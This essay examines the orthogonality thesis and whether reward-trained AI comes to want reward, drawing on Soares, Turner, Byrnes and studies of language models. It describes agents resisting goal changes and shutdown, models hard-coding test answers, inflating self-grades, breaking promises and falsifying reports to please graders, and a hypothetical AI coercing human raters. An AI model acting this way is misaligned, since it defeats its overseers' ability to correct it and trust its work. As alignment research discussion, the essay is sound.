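The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on whether an agent can want things outside its own head, since a robot that cared only about its internal counter could still be clever or dim. But if the story's philosophers were right, every agent would have the same kind of goal, one about its own internal state, and nobody could build Bostrom's agent that wants to count grains of sand. The story defends the "any final goal" half of the thesis by arguing that a goal can be about stamps, sand or anything else in the world that the agent's model can represent.

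Soares's narrator could also have offered to rewrite the robot's program so that it would want a high counter. Bostrom argues that agents usually have a reason to refuse such changes, because they are more likely to achieve their present goals if they still have those goals later. Miles compares changing a final goal to taking a pill that would make you want to murder your children.

Suppose the robot predicts that it will end up with 1,000 stamps if it stays as it is and 10 if the narrator rewrites it. It will refuse to be rewritten. But if the narrator adds 5,000 stamps that the rewritten robot will keep, it will accept, because 5,010 is more than 1,000. Miles allows for some bizarre exceptions, but he goes too far when he says that a goal you would rationally change was never a final goal. The robot agrees to the change because it wants stamps. In Bostrom's more realistic case, an agent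 makes keeping its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

### Would a counter-directed machine be harmless?

A machine that wanted only a high counter could set the counter to its maximum, but whether it would then leave everyone alone depends on how long it wants the number to stay high. If it cares only about the next second, it has little left to do, but if it wants the number to stay high for as long as possible, it has a reason to stop people from resetting the counter or switching off the power. Bostrom argues more generally that an agent with a goal for the future usually has a reason to preserve itself, even if it places no value on its own survival.

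Such a machine might never run out of precautions. If it cut the yearly chance of a reset from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, it could expect the counter to last about 10,000 years instead of 1,000. A machine that could affect only its own memory couldn't do much to prevent a reset, but a more capable one might treat the people around it as a threat to its counter.

### Would understanding morality change its mind?

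Moral realists believe there are objective moral facts. A realist might argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these facts and lose interest in stamps. This argument works only if intelligence brings moral understanding and that understanding changes what the agent wants.

Hume denied the second step, because he thought beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom says Hume's view would support orthogonality, but he doesn't rely on it. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them. Or it might plan extremely well but lack whatever faculty it needs to fully understand moral facts.

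Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants. Bostrom's position is more careful than Miles's claim that there is nothing to judge final goals against, which a realist would deny.

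Miles adds that the stamp collector could understand human ethics perfectly and use that understanding only to manipulate people into giving it stamps. A moral realist can answer that predicting what people will call wrong is different from grasping that it is wrong, but then a machine could presumably be superb at the first without doing the second. To refute the orthogonality thesis, the realist has to show that no agent can become very good at planning without also coming to understand morality and being moved by it. That claim is much harder to believe than moral realism. Soares's story doesn't bear on this dispute, because a realist can agree that agents care about the outside world.

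*Emergent Morality in AI Weakens the Orthogonality Thesis*, a LessWrong post, makes the narrower objection that the gap between "is" and "ought", though a strong argument about final goals, is a weak one about how an agent pursues them. This objection has some merit, since an agent that needs people's cooperation may have good reasons to deal honestly with them. But those reasons apply to a stamp collector only while honesty gets it more stamps, and they don't change its final goal.

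### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, disputes the stronger claim about which agents to expect. It grants that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible. But it denies that we should expect a crude goal picked up in training to survive in an AI that reflects on itself and keeps improving itself. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, it argues that competition favours agents that value intelligence itself, though it doesn't predict that those agents will be kind to us.

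One of its arguments is that a crude goal takes effort to maintain. The agent has to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its picture of physics changes, as de Blanc's agent had to do with its corridor. A rival that aimed directly at greater capability could avoid this work and gain an advantage. But "intelligence" and "capability" are also concepts that an agent has to find in its new model, and they don't seem easier to find than "paperclip".

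*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an earlier post, emphasizes that making paperclips uses up resources. Suppose one AI doubles its resources every year, while another uses 1% of its resources to make paperclips and doubles the rest. After a century, the first will have about 2.7 times the resources of the second. That could matter in a close contest. However, a patient paperclip maximizer could reinvest everything and make its paperclips after the competition was over. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that such an agent can value intelligence as a means, but doubts that its goal would survive long enough. Even an AI with no rivals left would have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for new threats.

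The essay also uses human history to suggest that an AI's goals might broaden as it became more intelligent, just as an urge to explore the next valley has grown into a wish to map the cosmic microwave background. The comparison is suggestive, but the essay admits that the same people who map the cosmos still like sugar. One commenter pointed out that ants do very well without much intelligence, and that small, fast-copying agents might outcompete clever ones. Soares replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

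Another commenter asked who holds the view the essay attacks, since writers on LessWrong had long discussed how goals might change along with an agent's world model. But the essay makes a fair point against taking Soares's robot as a model of every AI. The robot's goal stays the same while its world model improves because its program keeps the two apart. The essay argues that real neural networks are messier, and that learning may change their goals along with their beliefs. It lists observations that would count against this claim, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes in how they represent the world.

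Even if the essay is right about what goals drift toward, the philosophers in Soares's story are still wrong. An AI that came to want more intelligence and more options would want computers, energy and knowledge of the world around it, and raising the number in its counter would give it none of those.

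## Whether systems trained by reward come to want reward

Soares's robot wants stamps because its program counts the stamps in each predicted outcome and compares the totals. Engineers who train a neural network by reinforcement learning instead write a rule for assigning reward, and the training process uses that reward to adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A stamp collector trained this way might end up wanting stamps, the reward it got for stamps, or something else that correlated with both. The allegory shows that a machine can want stamps, but it doesn't show that this kind of training would produce one that does.

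### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who did his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, thought that many of his colleagues assumed a system trained by reward would try to get reward. He argued against this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his account, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and so builds up whatever habits of thought produce those actions, even if those habits don't involve thinking about reward.

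REINFORCE, one of the algorithms he had in mind, shows why. After each action it changes the weights *θ* by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network takes action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the reward that followed, and *α* sets the step size. A reward of 1 makes the action more likely next time, and a reward of 0 changes nothing. The reward only scales the change to the weights, so the network can learn from it without representing it.

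Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is presumably processing trash and cans at the time, so each press strengthens routines for spotting trash and putting it away. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would train it to press the button more, and a robot that cares about trash can foresee that it would then stop putting trash away. So it has the same reason not to press the button that the stamp robot had to refuse a rewritten program.

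One objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours robots that head for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim in life.

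Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Soares's narrator gave the robot a similar choice, between getting one stamp and having its counter show ten, though Turner's essay doesn't cite the story. The robot chose the stamp, but people don't always choose that way. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people would prefer the pleasure of eating pizza, without the pizza, to pizza that gave them no pleasure. That doesn't make them reward optimizers, since the same people may refuse to let a psychologist shoot their dog, and Turner doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signal.

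### Networks that learn to pursue reward

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that an algorithm that contains nothing about seeking reward can still produce a network that seeks it. Suppose REINFORCE trains a simple network to pull one of two levers, and only the left one gives reward. The network learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps doing so if someone stops the training and then moves the reward to the right lever. Turner's description fits this network well.

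Gwern then gives the network a memory and its past rewards as input. After training, with its weights frozen, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, when the levers swap, and then abruptly switches to the right one. It has learned to infer from its past rewards which lever gives reward.

Gwern's example is a good reply to anyone who thinks training by reward can't produce a reward-seeker. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to algorithms like REINFORCE, which don't themselves plan with a world model. Gwern's example uses such an algorithm, so the note doesn't exclude it. But the example doesn't show that the network prefers reward to doing its task, because getting the reward is the whole task.

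The same discussion included AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches for the moves most likely to win, as another example of a system that optimizes reward. AlphaZero does optimize reward, but its reward depends on the position on the board. It looks for winning positions much as Soares's robot looks for stamps, and neither considers how to alter the memory that stores the score.

A different argument for expecting reward-seeking starts from the variety of tasks in modern training. A system that solves mazes and writes sonnets uses its maze skills only in mazes, but thoughts about how to get reward could help with both, so training would strengthen those thoughts more often. Turner conceded this possibility in 2022. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar case for motives that apply in every context, including reward-seeking.

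But a wish to do what the user asked would also help with both mazes and sonnets, and if the scores always matched what users wanted, training would strengthen it as often as a wish for reward. Where a grader makes mistakes, a system that aims for whatever the grader rewards will score higher than one that aims for what the user wanted. How far broad training favours reward-seeking therefore depends partly on how often the scores are wrong and whether the system can tell when they are.

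### Desires that drift towards the reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects future AI to learn somewhat as brains do. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he describes an agent that plans using a world model and a learned set of desires, which rate the outcomes it imagines. He compares the rule that trains the desires to a little demon that edits them whenever they don't match the reward signal. If the agent rates something at 10 and then gets a reward of −5, the error is −15, and the rule lowers the rating of whatever the agent was thinking about.

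The agent's desires attach to concepts in its world model, so they can be about food, friends, or the reward signal, once the agent has a concept of it. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where the agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, where it wants nothing else. He thinks nearly all people have at most the weak kind.

One of his reasons is that the first concept to predict a reward tends to keep the credit for it. A child learns that candy is rewarding, and years later learns that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward equally well. By then the thought of candy already predicts the reward correctly, so the prediction error is zero. The learning rule therefore changes nothing, and the adult doesn't start to crave the brain signals.

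Byrnes sounded more worried in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He argues that if the learning rule keeps running, an agent's desires come to match the reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes. An agent whose reward depends on human feedback might force people to give good feedback by kidnapping their families.

The two accounts are compatible, because the error stays at zero only as long as what the agent wants matches what brings reward. Suppose engineers had trained the stamp robot with rewards from the sensor in its inventory. A real stamp brings the reward of 1 that the robot expects, so its desires don't change. If it ever shows the sensor five fakes, expecting no reward, it gets a reward of 5. The error is then 5, and fakes become more attractive to it.

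A robot that wants real stamps has no reason to try fake ones, and if it understands its own training, it has a reason to avoid them. Byrnes avoids cigarettes on the same principle. But he points out that an AI could do the same to protect desires that its makers want to correct. A robot might also try the fakes by accident, before it understood what they would do to it. Turner advised keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can foresee the effects of pressing it.

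### What Soares expects from training

Soares came to doubt that training would produce an agent with a goal as simple as his robot's. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner sketched how engineers might use rewards to train an AI to care about diamonds. Soares answered that an AI trained only around diamonds would never learn to think very well. If its makers moved it to environments that demanded thought, the rewards would also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the drive that seemed to be for diamonds might be for glittering things, or for being near diamonds. And he saw no reason why caring about diamonds should prevail when the AI began to reflect on its conflicting drives.

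That December, Turner added a note that his plan was not meant to produce an AI that maximizes only diamonds, which he thought extremely hard. Soares had already addressed the more modest aim. He doubted that training would instil any real concern for diamonds, and expected an AI that pursued the nearby goals to fill the universe with something that wasn't quite diamond.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky defend a similar view in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to…?*, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner, and would most likely come to like a mixture of many such things. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, so we can't tell from the painting which ones the AI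 has.

They also ran an informal online poll about evolution's "goal", asking whether people would pay a dollar to have a million children born the next year each carry one of their chromosomes. By evolution's standards that is worth about 21,700 children, yet 48.9% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. They warn against taking the poll seriously, since the hypothetical offer came from "a shady superbeing" and the respondents were Yudkowsky's followers.

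So Soares still thinks that an AI can want things outside its head, and he fears that it will want the wrong ones. The supplement does allow for goals closer to reward. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* says that "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" both fit the data that companies train chatbots on. It says that in practice chatbots are learning to get a thumbs-up from users, and cites their flattery as evidence. But it also compares the flattery to a squirrel's instinct to hoard nuts. Just as a squirrel can hoard by instinct without planning for winter, a chatbot can flatter by habit without trying to get a thumbs-up, so the flattery alone doesn't show whether it is trying to get one.

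### Cheating on the test and wanting the grade

By 2025, language models were cheating on programming tasks so often that people asked Turner whether this had proved him wrong. In December he replied that it hadn't. Most of the cheating was specification gaming, which means scoring well by an unintended solution. For example, a model asked to write a function might hard-code the answers that the tests check for. It may have learned only that this is how to finish a programming task. A reward optimizer would instead care about the score itself, and might overwrite the program that calculates it.

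Turner later withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so it will form other goals first, just as people love their friends long before they hear of dopamine. But language models learn the concept of reward by predicting huge amounts of human text before reinforcement learning begins, so training may be able to strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. The text also contains many stories about clever AIs that pursue reward, and a model might imitate them. For these and other reasons, Turner thought reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022.

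He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce reward-seeking, and he said what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish results from a trained system that, across varied tasks, chose more reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time when it could not have both. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and nobody could have told it to maximize reward or shown it how. He also made a stricter prediction about whether this behaviour would still occur in a model that had never read about AI.

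Turner's main evidence was a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the training didn't produce a model that grabs reward whenever it can. It is weaker evidence about what the model wanted, because a model that cared about reward might leave the function alone if it expected to get caught, or might seek reward by pleasing the grader instead.

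*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks in which they graded their own work. When the grades determined the reward, the models gave themselves much higher grades without a matching gain in accuracy, especially on summaries. When the grades no longer affected the reward, the inflation shrank, though some overconfidence remained. In effect, the models had learned to raise their own counters. But REINFORCE's formula predicts the same result for a network with no interest in reward, because it makes high grades more likely whenever they bring high reward.

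Some models write, in their reasoning before they act, that they should do something to get a higher reward. Turner lists four possible explanations. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, it may be imitating what it has read about AIs, it may want reward as a means to something else, or it may want reward for its own sake.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

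In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research looked for a test of reward-seeking that didn't depend on written reasoning. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

One way to test whether a model wants reward is to tell it that its grader and its user want different things and see which it sides with, but models can recognize this as a test. In one transcript, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The philosophers in Soares's story had no evidence when they explained the robot's refusals in much the same way, but that explanation is a real possibility for some language models.

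The researchers therefore left the grader's preferences out of the prompt and instead trained each model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's automated grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy should write code in the style it thinks the grader prefers if the model cares about the grader, or the style it thinks users prefer if the model cares about users.

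The documents had to give two parties conflicting wishes because, when only one party's wishes were stated, models inferred the other's from them. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

For each feature, such as comprehensions, the team measured the gap

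$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here *p* is the share of answers with the feature when the model believes that the grader prefers it and the other party prefers the alternative, and *q* is the share when the model believes the reverse. Comparing log odds instead of shares keeps the measure useful when a feature is already very common or very rare. A positive gap means that the model's answers follow the grader's preference more than the other party's.

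To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. That is plausible, but a bias in the method could produce the same result.

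But a constant bias would not explain a change over time. The researchers tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, while the gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. The increase was clear on the short Python problems and weaker or uncertain on some other sets.

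Højmark and colleagues then raised the stakes. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. In one condition, the invented documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty. In the other condition they reversed the two. The models broke their promise at these rates:

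| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise close to 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so the notable result is the drop to 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In that case it usually kept its word and left the task unfinished, although it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. The models' liking for honesty can't explain the difference between the two columns, because keeping the promise was the honest choice in both. The team found a similarly large gap in a second test, where a model could falsify a report.

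This is close to the choice Turner describes between reward and the finished task, and the late checkpoint mostly chose the reward. But the result doesn't meet his conditions for being proved wrong. He asked for varied tasks and a system that tries to influence the reward signal, whereas this model only did what it thought the grader would like. It may even have treated the grader's standards as the best guide to what the task was, as a student might read a marking scheme to find out what a question means.

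The grader is a separate program, outside the model just as the stamps are outside the robot's head. So a model that wanted the grader's approval would also not be the machine that Soares's philosophers described.

The same method bears on Turner's distinction between gaming a test and wanting reward. Højmark and colleagues applied it to versions of two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b followed the grader's taste in comprehensions more than the original did, with the average gap rising from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. A narrow habit of skipping difficult tests wouldn't make a model care whether its grader likes comprehensions, so training in specification gaming can also make a model more interested in its grader, though the size of the effect differed greatly between the two models.

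None of these results shows whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Redwood Research gives a reason to expect that a model would want approval for its own sake. A model that seeks approval only as a means must also keep the reasoning that tells it when to stop, and it may lose that reasoning if it never uses it in training. This is an argument about what training favours, not a measurement. The two kinds of model would behave alike while a grader was watching, but once nobody could correct it, the model that had sought approval as a means would have no further reason to seek it.
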